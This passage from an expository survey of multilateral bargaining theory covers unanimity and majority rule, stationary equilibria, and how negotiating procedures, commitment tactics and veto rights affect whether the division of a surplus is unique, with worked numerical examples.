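This delay is efficient. Before the first round, the parties expect a combined 1.82, compared with 1.5 if they agreed immediately whatever the surplus. A single owner who could cash in the surplus only once would settle in the same rounds, because the owner would compare the current surplus with the same W. With a discount factor below two thirds, both the owner and the three parties would settle in the first round. Economists have since applied this kind of model to committees that set internet standards.

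Delay in the general model can be inefficient. Breccia (2006), in *Sequential Bargaining in a Stochastic Environment*, reports Merlo and Wilson's conclusion that parties who delay may be unable to agree now on every outcome that depends on future conditions, in which case a stationary equilibrium need not be efficient.

Breccia studies a firm and a union that bargain over a fixed wage for a project whose cash flow fluctuates. The firm must pay a fixed cost to start the project. They wait until the cash flow reaches a certain level and then agree immediately. The equilibrium is unique and efficient, but agreement comes later than under the Nash solution.

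Risk aversion complicates the uniqueness proof. If parties value every unit equally, lowering B's threshold by one unit gives the proposer one unit more. Risk-averse parties value an extra unit less the more they already have, so the proposer can gain much more from the same change than B loses. A small change in the parties' expectations can then cause a larger change in the resulting thresholds, so more than one set of expectations may be consistent.

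Merlo and Wilson rule this out with a contraction condition, which ensures that such changes shrink as they feed back. *Uniqueness of equilibrium payoffs in the stochastic model of bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2020) gives a condition for risk-averse parties under unanimity that implies Merlo and Wilson's and is easy to check in applications. Evdokimov's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still have a unique equilibrium.

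### Other groups of veto holders

Kalandrakis takes a different approach to uniqueness that also covers what he calls oligarchic rules. Under such a rule, every member of a fixed group has a veto, and a proposal passes if the whole group consents. Unanimity is the case in which the group includes everyone. A rule that gives A a veto but also requires the vote of either B or C is not oligarchic, because A's consent is not enough and A can choose its partner.

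When a proposer cannot choose among partners, one equation per party describes the equilibrium. Each equation sets a party's threshold equal to the threshold that follows from everyone's proposals. Kalandrakis looks at the determinant of the matrix of derivatives of these equations, which measures how they respond together to small changes in the thresholds. If the determinant is always positive or always negative across all possible thresholds, there is only one stationary equilibrium. Roughly, the number of solutions with one sign minus the number with the other must equal one, so if all solutions have the same sign, there can be only one.

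For dividing a unit under unanimity, the determinant is

Π(1 − δᵢ) + Σᵢ δᵢpᵢ Π(1 − δₕ),

where the last product covers every party h other than i. It is positive whenever all the discount factors are below 1. In the three-party example it is about 0.0067.

Even when behaviour ignores history, the equilibrium may not be unique if the parties bargain over a common policy instead of shares. Kalandrakis constructs a four-party example under unanimity with a continuous range of stationary equilibria. In it, two parties propose the middle of a line of policies, and the other two propose points on opposite sides, equally far from the middle. That distance varies from one equilibrium to another. The example is fragile because, under his conditions on the parties' preferences, almost all discount factors give a finite, odd number of stationary equilibria. That number can still be three, so this result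 does not guarantee uniqueness.

### Should parties ignore history?

All these results assume that the parties do not react to past offers and refusals. Some protocols have several stationary equilibria or none, and even a unique one predicts the outcome only if the parties have a reason to ignore this history.

Parties may ignore history because simple plans are easier to learn and carry out. David Baron and Ehud Kalai used this idea in 1993 to single out the stationary equilibrium of a division game under majority rule. Chatterjee and Sabourian (2000), in *Multiperson Bargaining and Strategic Complexity*, apply it to unanimity. In their definition, as quoted by Okbay, one strategy is more complex than another if the two are otherwise identical but the first sometimes uses information from outside the current stage of bargaining. Complexity is only a tie-breaker, so a party picks the simpler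 of two strategies when both give it the same payoff.

A small preference for simpler strategies removes much of the dependence on history. A party that remembers past refusals in order to punish someone gains nothing from that memory if the punishment never happens. Chatterjee and Sabourian show that, in a Nash equilibrium with complexity costs, the parties behave in a stationary way and delay is limited.

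Complexity costs alone do not narrow the range of divisions, because Nash equilibrium allows empty threats, which need no memory. Chatterjee and Sabourian rule out the equilibria that rely on these threats by adding noise to the game. With both noise and complexity costs, only the division from the stationary subgame perfect equilibrium is left.

The argument depends on how one measures complexity. Chatterjee and Sabourian's measure penalises any use of the past. Counting the states a strategy needs would not rule out Shaked's strategies, because they need so few. Penalising use of the past makes sense if remembering takes effort. But negotiators often keep records anyway, for instance to report to a government or a board, and can consult them easily. They then have less reason to give up a strategy that uses those records.

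The folk theorem by Herings and colleagues is a more serious problem. It shows that when parties are patient, strategies that look back only one round can support the full range of divisions, without coin tosses or any other public random signal. The division is therefore no longer unique when the assumption that behaviour ignores history is relaxed slightly.

Stability cannot decide between stationarity and Shaked's equilibrium, because each sustains itself once everyone expects it. A party gains nothing by using the past when the others ignore it, but in Shaked's equilibrium, where the others reward whoever refuses a low offer, a party that ignores past refusals does no better and may do worse.

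Modellers also do not need stationarity to guarantee that an equilibrium exists. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2017), in *Multi-Lateral Strategic Bargaining Without Stationarity*, prove that subgame perfect equilibria exist in a general class of multilateral bargaining games without it. Stationarity mainly adds a definite prediction, which is convenient for the modeller but gives the parties no reason to ignore history.

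Binmore and colleagues' objection that stationarity fixes what the parties believe also applies to the three-party example. Suppose party 1 offers parties 2 and 3 their 0.225 each, and they refuse twice, asking for 0.3 each. Under stationarity, party 1 must still expect them to accept 0.225 the third time. If it concludes that they will keep refusing, it may do better by offering 0.3, in which case parties 2 and 3 had good reason to refuse.

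## How the negotiating procedure makes or breaks uniqueness

Parties that ignore history reach a single division under the protocols described above, but other protocols can lead to several stationary equilibria, or to none in pure strategies. Some protocols produce a single division even when the parties remember every refusal. All these protocols let each party keep its veto and differ only in procedure.

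### When a refusal changes who proposes next

In Ray's protocol, whoever refuses first makes the next proposal, and the stationary equilibrium is unique. Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2014), in *Equilibrium delay and non-existence of equilibrium in unanimity bargaining games*, study a much wider class of procedures. The talks are always in some state, which determines who proposes and the order in which the others reply. After a refusal, the next state is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and on who refused.

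In the special cases studied earlier, the parties have pure stationary equilibria, in which each party takes one definite action in each state. They agree without delay, and as they become more patient the division approaches a single weighted Nash solution. Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski show that in the wider class a pure stationary equilibrium may not exist, the parties may delay agreement even when one exists, and there may be several limiting divisions.

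A small example from this class shows how the first two failures arise. A, B and C divide one unit with δ = 0.9. A proposes, then B replies, then C. If B or C refuses, the one who refused wins the permanent right to propose with probability p, and otherwise A proposes again. In a stationary equilibrium, a party with the permanent right to propose takes the whole unit, because the others can never improve their position by refusing.

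Suppose everyone expects A to make an acceptable offer in each round. If B's share is b, refusing gives B the whole unit a round later with probability p, and b with probability 1 − p. B therefore accepts only if

b ≥ 0.9(p + (1 − p)b).

With p = 0.05, B and C each need 0.310 and A keeps 0.379. With p = 0.2, they each need 0.643, or 1.29 units in total, but A has only one unit to divide, so the parties cannot agree.

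Now suppose everyone expects the talks to fail in each round, still with p = 0.2. B replies first and refuses until it wins the right to propose, which is worth 0.643 to B at the start. C gets nothing, because B always refuses before C can reply. If C could decide, refusing would win it the unit with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, so C would accept anything above 0.18. A can offer B a little over 0.643 and C a little over 0.18, and keep about 0.177. Since A gets nothing if the talks fail, it makes this offer, and the expectation of failure is wrong.

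If the players expect an agreement, C demands more than A is willing to give, but if they expect failure, C accepts little enough for A to reach an agreement. There is therefore no pure stationary equilibrium. There is a stationary equilibrium in which A randomises, offering B 0.643 and C 0.357 and keeping nothing in about 38% of rounds, and making an offer that B refuses in the rest. A is indifferent between the two because it gets nothing either way.

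The outcome depends on how much a refusal is likely to win:

| Chance p that a refuser wins the right to propose | Pure stationary equilibrium, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.11 | Agreement in the first round |
| Between 0.11 and 0.30 | None |
| 0.30 or more | B refuses until it wins |

With p = 0.4, B expects 0.783 and the others expect nothing, so the wait destroys more than a fifth of the surplus. With p = 1, the refuser is certain to get the whole unit in the next round. Shaked's parties had to remember this reward and agree to give it. Here the rules guarantee it, so parties that ignore past offers can still fail to agree.

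The possibility of several limits also affects how well the Nash solution can predict the outcome. In the earlier result by the same three authors, each party's weight was the share of rounds in which it would propose if the talks went on forever. When the next proposer depends on who refuses, that share varies with which party refuses, so the protocol alone no longer determines the weights.

A chair uses this kind of procedure when they ask whichever delegation blocks a draft to write the next one. The example suggests that this is harmless if the objector gets one turn at the draft, as in Ray's protocol, but risky if the objector might keep control of it.

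### Binding oneself to a minimum demand

Parties can also change a negotiation by limiting what they can accept before anyone makes an offer. Thomas Schelling described this tactic in 1956. A government might promise its voters that it will not settle for less than some amount, or send a delegate without the authority to accept less. Hanken School of Economics' *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays* gives the example of Turkey's public stance before NATO voted on admitting Finland and Sweden. The two countries agreed to lift arms embargoes and adopt counter-terrorism policies that Turkey had demanded, and the United States authorised a sale of fighter jets.

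*Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) adds this tactic to bargaining with randomly drawn proposers. At the start of each round, every party announces the smallest share it will accept. Each announcement binds with probability ρ, independently of the others. Otherwise the party has a "loophole" that frees it to accept less. A government might find a loophole when new evidence undermines the reason it gave for its demand. Everyone sees which announcements bind before the proposer is drawn. Commitments last only one round, and the paper considers only stationary equilibria.

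Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium with delay. For example, with three parties, δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, each party demands 0.455, and a party with a loophole accepts 0.273, its continuation value. If two or more parties are bound, their demands and the third party's minimum add up to at least 1.18, so no deal is possible. If only one is bound, it gets 0.455 and the others get 0.273 each. If none is bound, the proposer gets 0.455.

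The parties agree in half of all rounds, and delay reduces their combined expected payoff from 1 to 0.909. A party that demanded more than 0.455 would never get it, even if both of the others were free to compromise. A lower demand helps only if it allows a deal when one of the others is also bound. The party would have to lower its demand to 0.273 for that, and it can get that much anyway by waiting. Each party therefore does best by demanding 0.455 and hoping that the others are free to compromise.

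A better equilibrium, in which each party demands one third and they agree at once, exists only if commitments are reliable enough. When a responder in this equilibrium has a loophole, it accepts 0.3 and the proposer keeps the 0.033 saved. A party might try to capture this saving by demanding 0.367 instead of 0.333. Its demand matters only when it binds, and then there are two cases:

- Both of the others are bound, with probability ρ². The deal fails and the party gets one third a round later, which costs it 0.033.
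- At least one of the others has a loophole, with probability 1 − ρ². The party gains 0.033 if it is a responder, which happens two times in three. As proposer it would have had the saving anyway.

The higher demand doesn't pay if (2/3)(1 − ρ²) ≤ ρ², so ρ must be at least √(2/5), or about 0.632. The discount factor drops out because it changes the gain and the loss in the same proportion. Miettinen and Vanberg show that for n parties the condition is

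ρ ≥ ((n − 1)/(2n − 1))^(1/(n − 1)),

and that below this level every stationary equilibrium involves delay, including those in which the parties make different demands.

A larger group causes problems in both equilibria. With more parties, it is more likely that at least one has a loophole, so demanding extra is more tempting. In the aggressive equilibrium, a deal requires all but one of the parties to have loopholes at the same time, which is less likely in a larger group. The table applies Miettinen and Vanberg's formulas to groups of different sizes.

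| Parties | Lowest ρ at which immediate agreement is an equilibrium | Expected rounds to a deal in the aggressive equilibrium, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.632 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.816 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 0.920 | 93 |
| 20 | 0.963 | about 50,000 |

More reliable commitments do not make the prediction firmer. With three parties and ρ = 0.1, delay is unavoidable but loses only 0.3% of the surplus. With ρ = 0.9, there is an equilibrium with immediate agreement that gives each party one third, but there is also the aggressive equilibrium, in which agreement takes about 36 rounds on average and each party gets only 0.075. The model does not determine which equilibrium the parties will play, even though no party's strategy depends on what happened in earlier rounds.

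In groups of four or more there can also be intermediate equilibria, which need some loopholes but fewer than the aggressive one. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, derive these for a variant in which the proposer's own commitment lapses, and find that the shortest delay across all equilibria increases with the number of parties. An extra party makes any given number of loopholes more likely, which would speed up agreement if demands stayed the same. But it also makes higher demands more attractive, so the quicker outcomes stop being equilibria.

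Meeting more often makes immediate agreement possible but does not guarantee it. If loopholes arrive at random, few arise between meetings that are close together. An aggressive demand is then unlikely to catch another party with a loophole, so immediate agreement becomes an equilibrium. The aggressive equilibrium also survives, but its payoffs fall towards zero because several parties almost never have loopholes in the same short interval. Delay is then a failure of coordination, whereas it can be unavoidable when meetings are rare. Miettinen and Vanberg add that this result assumes parties can renew their commitments before every meeting, however soon it comes.

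The result is very different when a proposal can pass without everyone's consent. Suppose there are three parties and a proposal needs two votes. If one responder's binding demand is high, the proposer seeks the other's vote instead. Each responder therefore gains by demanding slightly less than its rival, until neither demands more than its continuation value. With δ = 0.9, the proposer keeps 0.7, one responder gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing.

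The parties agree immediately, and each expects one third before the proposer is drawn. Stationary equilibrium payoffs are unique for every quota below n, so replacing unanimity with an all-but-one rule is enough for uniqueness, even in a group of twenty.

This result relies on the model's assumption that an outvoted party gets zero and never less. A real rule may leave an outvoted party worse off than no rule, and Miettinen and Vanberg name this as the main drawback their model leaves out. They also note that unanimity gives a more equal division than majority rule when commitments are reliable and the parties coordinate on the efficient equilibrium.

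### Letting a satisfied party leave

Procedures can also remove the multiplicity Shaked found, without any assumption that behaviour is stationary, because Shaked's threats work only while A must satisfy B and C at the same time.

One remedy is to let a party that accepts its offer take its share and leave. *Multilateral Bargaining* (Krishna and Serrano, 1996) extends Rubinstein's game to n players this way. One party makes an offer to each of the others, then bargains with anyone who refused over what is left. The following calculation assumes that whoever refuses makes the next offer.

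Suppose expectations are as bad for A as possible, so that C expects to get the whole unit if it refuses A's offer. The whole unit next round is worth 0.9 today, so C will accept slightly more than 0.9 however B responds. That leaves about 0.1 for A and B to divide. If B refuses, it makes the first offer in a two-party negotiation with A in the next round and gets 0.053, worth 0.047 today. A can therefore offer B 0.047 and keep 0.053.

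That share is small, whereas a proposer who deviates under Shaked's strategies gets nothing. Because any proposer can secure a share this way, nobody can expect the whole unit after a refusal. As in two-party bargaining, this narrows the possible divisions until only one is left.

That division follows from the two-party formula. If C accepts c, then B can refuse and bargain with A over 1 − c, so B accepts

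b = δ(1 − c)/(1 + δ).

C's minimum has the same form, with b in place of c. If a is A's share, then 1 − c = a + b, so B's equation reduces to b = δa. Likewise, c = δa. A therefore gets 1/(1 + 2δ), and B and C each get δ/(1 + 2δ). With δ = 0.9, the shares are 0.357, 0.321 and 0.321, which are also the stationary shares when the first refuser proposes next.

Krishna and Serrano connect their procedure to a property called consistency, which means that if one party leaves with its share, the others divide the remainder as they would if they had bargained over that amount alone. Here A and B hold 0.679 between them. If the two negotiated over only that amount and A made the first offer, A would get 0.357, the same share it has now.

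Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, break talks among n parties into n − 1 two-party meetings, each run by Rubinstein's rules. In each meeting, one party leaves with an agreed share and the other goes on to the next. They show that the subgame perfect equilibrium is unique. They consider two versions, which differ in who leaves, and in both the division approaches the Nash solution.

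The logic is easy to follow with three parties. Suppose A offers B a share, and if B accepts, B leaves and A bargains with C over the rest. If B refuses, B makes the next offer, and now A is the one who would leave. The last meeting is an ordinary two-party negotiation, so whoever opens it gets 1/(1 + δ) of what remains. B therefore accepts a share b if

b ≥ δ(1 − b)/(1 + δ),

which gives the same 0.357, 0.321 and 0.321 as before.

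B cannot use Shaked's threat here because C is not part of this negotiation. If B refuses a fair offer and demands everything in the next round, only A has to reply. A has no reason to accept, because it can refuse and make the next offer itself, and no third party would be rewarded for rejecting that offer.

A unique equilibrium need not divide the unit evenly. If the rules always had B settle and leave first, whoever had made the offer, B would get 0.474, A 0.277 and C 0.249, because B would divide the whole unit with A alone and A would then have to split its part with C. The inequality remains as δ approaches 1, with B's share approaching one half and the others' shares approaching one quarter each. Before the talks begin, the parties would then have a reason to fight over who settles first.

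Uniqueness under the exit procedure also depends on the parties seeing each other's offers, because the smallest share B should accept depends on what C takes. With δ = 0.9, B should accept 0.321 if C was also offered 0.321, but should hold out for 0.426 if C was offered only 0.1. If B sees only its own offer, it has to guess C's. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, study a procedure with exit in which responders learn only their own shares, and find several equilibrium outcomes again.

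An earlier paper, *Multilateral bargaining with imperfect information* (Baliga and Serrano, 1995), found one agreement when the parties lose a lot by waiting and many when they lose little. In its model, responders are optimistic after an unexpected offer and refuse any cut to their own share. These equilibria require less of the parties than Shaked's, because no one has to promise the whole unit to a party that refuses.

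### Settling one share at a time

Another procedure, sequential share bargaining, keeps all parties in the negotiation but settles their shares one at a time. The parties first bargain over A's share alone, and all of them must consent to it before they move on to the next share. They reply in a prescribed order, and the equilibrium payoffs are unique at every discount factor.

In one procedure, A, B and C take turns, in that order, proposing A's share. Once all three agree, B opens a two-party negotiation with C over the rest. This second stage is Rubinstein's game, so B gets 1/(1 + δ) of the remainder and C gets δ/(1 + δ), whatever happened earlier. In the first stage, B and C therefore both want A's share to be small.

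Let a be A's share when A proposes. When C proposes, it offers A what A could get by waiting one round for its own turn, which is δa. When B proposes, A would have to wait two rounds, so B offers δ²a. When A proposes, it must leave B and C as much as they could get by refusing and letting B propose:

1 − a = δ(1 − δ²a), which gives a = 1/(1 + δ + δ²).

With δ = 0.9 and a fixed order of proposers, A gets 0.369, B gets 0.332 and C gets 0.299 if the parties ignore the history of play. Here, they can also base their strategies on that history.

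Shaked's construction fails because the parties have no way to reward B alone. If B refuses a proposal that gives A too much, the parties can reward B only by giving A a smaller share, which benefits C in the same proportion. B and C then split the remainder in their own two-party negotiation, in which C will not settle for nothing. Even if B and C expected A to get zero in the next round, that would be worth 0.9 today to the two of them together, so A could leave them 0.9 and keep 0.1.

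One of the other two parties might still refuse A's offer, but only if it would gain by waiting, and then the other would gain too. In effect, A faces a single opponent. With more than three parties, at each stage the same is true of those whose shares are still undecided, as long as the later stages have only one possible result.

### Which procedures suit a common rule

Exit works most naturally when the parties are dividing something that already exists, such as an inheritance or a budget surplus. A satisfied heir can take the money and leave. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, uses the term "pure bargaining problem" for cases where only the whole group can create any surplus, such as budget talks among countries with vetoes. Negotiating a common rule that binds everyone is often a pure bargaining problem. C cannot take a third of the gains and leave before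 A and B have agreed on the rule, because the gains don't exist yet.

Someone could pay C in advance from other funds, but would lose that money if A and B failed to agree. A more practical option is for C to sign irrevocably, approving the terms that concern it and giving up its veto over the rest, so A and B could settle their own terms. C would still have to wait for its gains until A and B finished, and would need protection against changes that reduce those gains. If A and B could rewrite a definition that C's terms depend on, C would have given up its veto without securing its share. A careful C would then refuse to sign first, and the talks would again need everyone's consent at the same time.

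Sequential share bargaining fits better, because nobody has to receive anything before the whole agreement is ready. It requires terms that can be set separately for each party, such as financial contributions, exemptions or transition periods, so it cannot be used for a single threshold that applies equally to everyone. The parties could negotiate these terms in an agreed order, settling each one before starting the next.

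Uniqueness also requires that closed items stay closed. Many negotiators insist that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, partly to allow trades between chapters. But if A can still veto the final package, A can refuse at the last stage and demand a better share. All three parties, not just B and C, are then bargaining over the whole unit again, and Shaked's rewards become possible. The parties would have to give up some useful trades between chapters to get a predictable division.

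None of these devices stops a party from binding itself in advance. Miettinen and Vanberg's remedy is to let the deal go ahead without one consent, but this is hard to apply when the rule is meant to cover the party that refused. The procedure could also make commitments less likely to bind, since the loss under unanimity becomes small when ρ is near zero. Schelling's tactic often relies on public statements, so keeping demands out of the press might help. The parties would still need to show each other their offers, because Baliga and Serrano's results suggest that secrecy among negotiators can bring back the multiple equilibria that a better procedure had removed.

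## When only some parties hold a veto

Miettinen and Vanberg's remedy for delay was to let a deal go ahead without one party's consent. Parties then compete to be included, which matters most when one party has to be in every deal and the rest can replace each other.

### Bargaining under majority rule

The standard model comes from Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989). The parties are legislators who want as much as possible for their own districts. In each round, a randomly drawn proposer suggests a division of one unit. All the parties vote at once, and the division takes effect if at least q of the n parties, counting the proposer, vote for it. Otherwise they wait a round and draw again. Nobody can amend a proposal before the vote.

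Suppose every party is equally likely to propose and behaves the same way in every round. Each then accepts any share of at least δ/n, as it does under unanimity with random proposers. The proposer gives this share to q − 1 other parties, gives the rest nothing and keeps what remains. With five parties, a quota of three and δ = 0.9, two parties get 0.18 each, two get nothing, and the proposer keeps 0.64. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give 0.18 to all four others and would keep 0.28. Before the proposer is chosen, each party expects 0.2 under either rule, so the lower quota makes each party's share riskier without changing its average.

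This prediction also depends on the parties ignoring history. An online summary of the paper, *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, gives the conditions under which any division can be a subgame perfect equilibrium outcome. There must be at least five parties, and

1 > δ > (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)).

The threshold for δ is 0.875 with five parties and about 0.69 with nine, and it falls towards one half as the group grows. Under unanimity, the threshold with five parties is only 0.25.

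Majority rule requires more patience because one refusal no longer stops a proposal. As in Shaked's construction, the parties punish a proposer who departs from the expected division by giving the whole unit to those who refuse, but now a majority must refuse and share it. The m parties with the smallest offers were together offered at most m/(n − 1), so they gain by refusing and waiting for the whole unit if δ > m/(n − 1). With an even number of parties, a bare majority is (n + 2)/2, which gives the formula above. With an odd number it is (n + 1)/2, and the same argument works above a slightly lower threshold, 0.75 for five parties.

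Three parties are too few for this. The proposer needs only one other vote, and no party can expect more than the whole unit in the next round, which is worth 0.9 now if δ = 0.9. The proposer can therefore always win a vote by offering slightly more than 0.9, and keep almost 0.1. With five parties it would need two votes, and the offers would total over 1.8, more than the whole unit. Three parties can still have other equilibria that depend on history. *Subgame Perfect Equilibria in Majoritarian Bargaining* characterises them, partly to test whether they can explain the varied offers and delays in laboratory experiments.

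### Unique payoffs for any set of winning coalitions

If the parties ignore history, their expected payoffs are unique under every quota. Eraslan (2002), in *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model*, proved this for all quotas below n, allowing recognition probabilities and discount factors to differ across parties.

She also showed that, if all parties are equally patient, a party's payoff never falls when it proposes more often, though it may not rise. Suppose three parties with δ = 0.9 propose with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Under unanimity, their expected payoffs equal these probabilities. When a deal needs only two votes, each party expects one third. If party 1's threshold were higher than the others', nobody would choose it as a partner, so all three thresholds end up equal. Party 1 proposes more often but receives an offer from another proposer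 in only 18% of rounds, compared with 41% for each of the others. Its payoff rises above one third only if it proposes in more than about 48% of rounds.

Patience can even lower a party's payoff. In the earlier unanimity example, with discount factors of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9 and equal chances of proposing, party 1 expected 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. When two votes are enough, party 1 expects 0.321 and the others 0.339 each, because a patient party holds out for more and proposers turn to someone else. Evdokimov cites a 2005 result by Tomohiko Kawamori that covers such cases: when the parties are similar enough, a party's expected payoff under majority rule falls as its own discount factor rises. Eraslan found that a party's payoff never falls with its own discount factor when all are equally likely to propose. The two results are consistent if Eraslan's payoff is the continuation value. As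 party 1's discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95, its continuation value rises from 0.3 to 0.305, while its expected payoff before the first draw falls.

Quotas treat all parties alike, so they cannot describe a rule under which only some have a veto. *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in coalitional bargaining* (Eraslan and McLennan, 2013) allows any list of groups to count as winning coalitions, and the list can differ from one proposer to another. There may also be rounds in which nobody proposes. The parties still divide a fixed unit, and their stationary equilibrium payoffs are still unique. Giving some parties a veto only shortens the list of winning coalitions, so the result covers every pattern of veto rights.

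### One veto holder among three parties

Suppose three parties have a discount factor of δ = 0.9 and equal chances of proposing, and an agreement needs party 1 and one of the others. Celik and Karabay (2016), in *Veto Players and Equilibrium Uniqueness in the Baron-Ferejohn Model*, solve this case and compare the veto holder to an asset owner who can sell to any one of several buyers.

Let a be party 1's threshold and b the threshold of each of the others. Party 1 proposes one time in three, pays b to one partner and keeps 1 − b. In the other rounds the proposer needs its consent and pays it a. Therefore

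a = 0.9((1/3)(1 − b) + (2/3)a), which gives a = 0.75(1 − b).

Party 2 also proposes one time in three, but it has to pay party 1 and keeps 1 − a. When party 1 proposes, it picks party 2 half the time. When party 3 proposes, it pays party 1 and party 2 gets nothing. Therefore

b = 0.9((1/3)(1 − a) + (1/6)b), which gives 0.85b = 0.3(1 − a).

The solution is a = 0.66 and b = 0.12. Party 1 keeps 0.88 when it proposes and gets 0.66 when it doesn't. Each of the others keeps 0.34 when it proposes and gets 0.12 when party 1 picks it.

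All three thresholds are 0.3 under unanimity, and also when any two parties can agree and nobody has a veto. Party 1 gains because it is the only party with a veto, so the others must compete for the remaining place in the deal.

Before the first draw, party 1 expects (2 − δ)/(6 − 5δ) and each of the others expects 2(1 − δ)/(6 − 5δ). Party 1's share grows quickly with patience:

| δ | Party 1 | Parties 2 and 3, each |
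|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.429 | 0.286 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.733 | 0.133 |
| 0.99 | 0.962 | 0.019 |

As δ approaches 1, party 1's expected share approaches 1. Party 1 takes part in every deal, so it always receives at least its threshold a, plus a bonus of 1 − a − b when it proposes. If this bonus stayed large while the loss from delay shrank to almost nothing, party 1 could gain by refusing every offer until it was the proposer, and its threshold would have to rise. The bonus must therefore shrink to zero, so a + b approaches 1. Since the three thresholds sum to a + 2b, which can't exceed 1, b must approach 0.

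Winter (1996), in *Voting and vetoing*, states the conclusion more strongly: parties without a veto earn zero in every equilibrium outcome. In Celik and Karabay's formula, their payoffs reach zero only in the limit as δ approaches 1, and each still expects 0.133 at δ = 0.9. The difference matters in talks where delay greatly reduces the value of an agreement.

Celik and Karabay's equations also cover larger groups in which several parties have a veto. With equal recognition probabilities, a veto holder expects

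1/n + ((n − q)/n) × (δ/(1 − δ)) × V,

where V is the expected payoff of a party without a veto. The factor n − q is the number of parties a proposer can leave out. If it is zero, the rule is unanimity and everyone expects 1/n. The United Nations Security Council has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and needs nine votes to pass a resolution. If its members divided a fixed unit with δ = 0.9, each permanent member would expect 0.152 and each elected member 0.024. With δ = 0.99, the five permanent members would together expect 97% of the unit.

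### Limiting the veto holder's advantage

Winter looks at two ways to reduce the power of veto holders, a deadline and a larger committee. In the three-party example, with only one round, the proposer takes everything, so each party expects one third. Party 1, the veto holder, expects 0.433 with two rounds and 0.508 with three, compared with 0.733 with no deadline. A short deadline helps the other parties because party 1 has less time to play them off against each other.

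Adding parties without a veto reduces the veto holder's share less when the parties are patient. Suppose two such parties join, and a deal now needs party 1, the veto holder, and any two of the other four. With δ = 0.9, party 1's expected share falls from 0.733 to 0.579. With δ = 0.99, it falls only from 0.962 to 0.927.

Lee (2013) finds in *Bargaining and Buyout* that parties without a veto can also get a positive payoff by combining. In the model, a party can pay another in advance for its resources and its rights in the negotiation. When one of three parties holds a veto, the other two sometimes combine before they deal with it. The veto holder then needs the consent of a single counterpart, so in effect both sides have a veto. But one of the two must pay the other before there is any gain to share, which is the same difficulty that Krishna and Serrano's exit procedure has with common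 rules. A veto helps its holder even more if the parties can reopen a division after agreeing on it. Celik and Karabay cite Salvatore Nunnari's finding that the veto holder then eventually gets the whole unit.

### The counting argument behind uniqueness

Eraslan and McLennan's proof uses fixed point index theory. A stationary equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a list of thresholds that results when the parties expect it and act on it.

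In the veto example, suppose everyone expects party 1's threshold to be a. The thresholds of parties 2 and 3 are then 0.353(1 − a) each, and party 1's continuation value is 0.194 + 0.706a. This value is above the expected threshold when a is 0 (0.194) and below it when a is 1 (0.9). The two are equal only at a = 0.66, which is the fixed point.

In other models, the resulting threshold may equal the expected one at several points. If the resulting threshold varies continuously with the expected one, starting above it and ending below it, it must cross from above to below exactly one more time than from below to above. Counting each downward crossing as +1 and each upward crossing as −1 therefore always gives a total of +1. The fixed point index extends this count to many thresholds at once, and it still works when a proposer is indifferent between partners, so that the same expectations can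 lead to a range of results.

As with Kalandrakis's determinant condition for unanimity, there can be only one equilibrium payoff if every equilibrium counts as +1. Evdokimov shows that when parties can leave each other out, an equilibrium always counts as +1 if every proposer strictly prefers one coalition. Several equilibrium payoffs are therefore possible only if a proposer is indifferent between coalitions in at least one equilibrium.

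Intuitively, with a fixed unit, competition keeps proposers indifferent between parties 2 and 3 by correcting any disturbance. If party 2's threshold rises slightly, proposers turn to party 3, so party 2 takes part in fewer deals and its threshold falls again.

### Unique payoffs with many strategies

Unique payoffs do not determine who joins the deal. When any two of three equally placed parties can make a deal, each proposer can toss a coin to choose a partner, or the parties can pick partners around a fixed circle. Celik and Karabay describe the whole set of possibilities. If party 1 picks party 2 in k% of its proposals, then party 2 must pick party 3, and party 3 must pick party 1, in k% of theirs. Any k from 0 to 100 works, because each party then takes part in two thirds of all deals, which is all that equal payoffs require.

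The equations leave even more freedom in larger groups. With n parties, there are n(n − 1) probabilities that one party picks another, and at most 2n − 1 independent equations to determine them. Three parties give six unknowns and at most five independent equations, and five parties give twenty unknowns and at most nine.

A veto can remove this freedom. In the three-party example, parties 2 and 3 must pick party 1, and party 1 must pick each of them equally often. If it always picked party 2, party 2's threshold would be 0.429(1 − a) and party 3's only 0.3(1 − a), so party 1 would do better by switching to party 3. So the strategies are unique as well as the payoffs. The model still doesn't determine which of the two will join party 1, but it gives each the same definite probability.

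Celik and Karabay prove that when all parties are equally likely to propose and there are fewer veto holders than votes needed, the stationary equilibrium strategies are unique if and only if a deal needs two votes and exactly one party has a veto. The number of other parties does not matter.

With two veto holders, equilibrium again leaves open which other party each of them includes in a deal. If a deal among four parties needs three votes, including those of parties 1 and 2, then party 1 could always add party 3 while party 2 always adds party 4, or each could toss a coin. Each of parties 3 and 4 is included equally often under both strategies, so nobody's payoff changes. With δ = 0.9, each veto holder expects 0.423 and each of the others 0.077.

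### When the gain depends on who joins

So far the parties have divided a gain of the same size whoever takes part. With a common rule, the size of the gain often depends on who joins. A large party may make the rule more valuable, while a reluctant one may join only if the rule is so weak that everyone gains less. Evdokimov reports that Eraslan and McLennan asked whether uniqueness would survive if the size of the gain varied with the proposer and the coalition. His examples show that uniqueness can fail even when the size depends only on who joins.

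In his first example, three parties have δ = 0.9 and equal chances of proposing, and any two can agree. Parties 2 and 3 together create a gain of 1, while any coalition that includes party 1 creates only 0.4. A proposer can pass, and the parties then wait a round and draw a proposer again.

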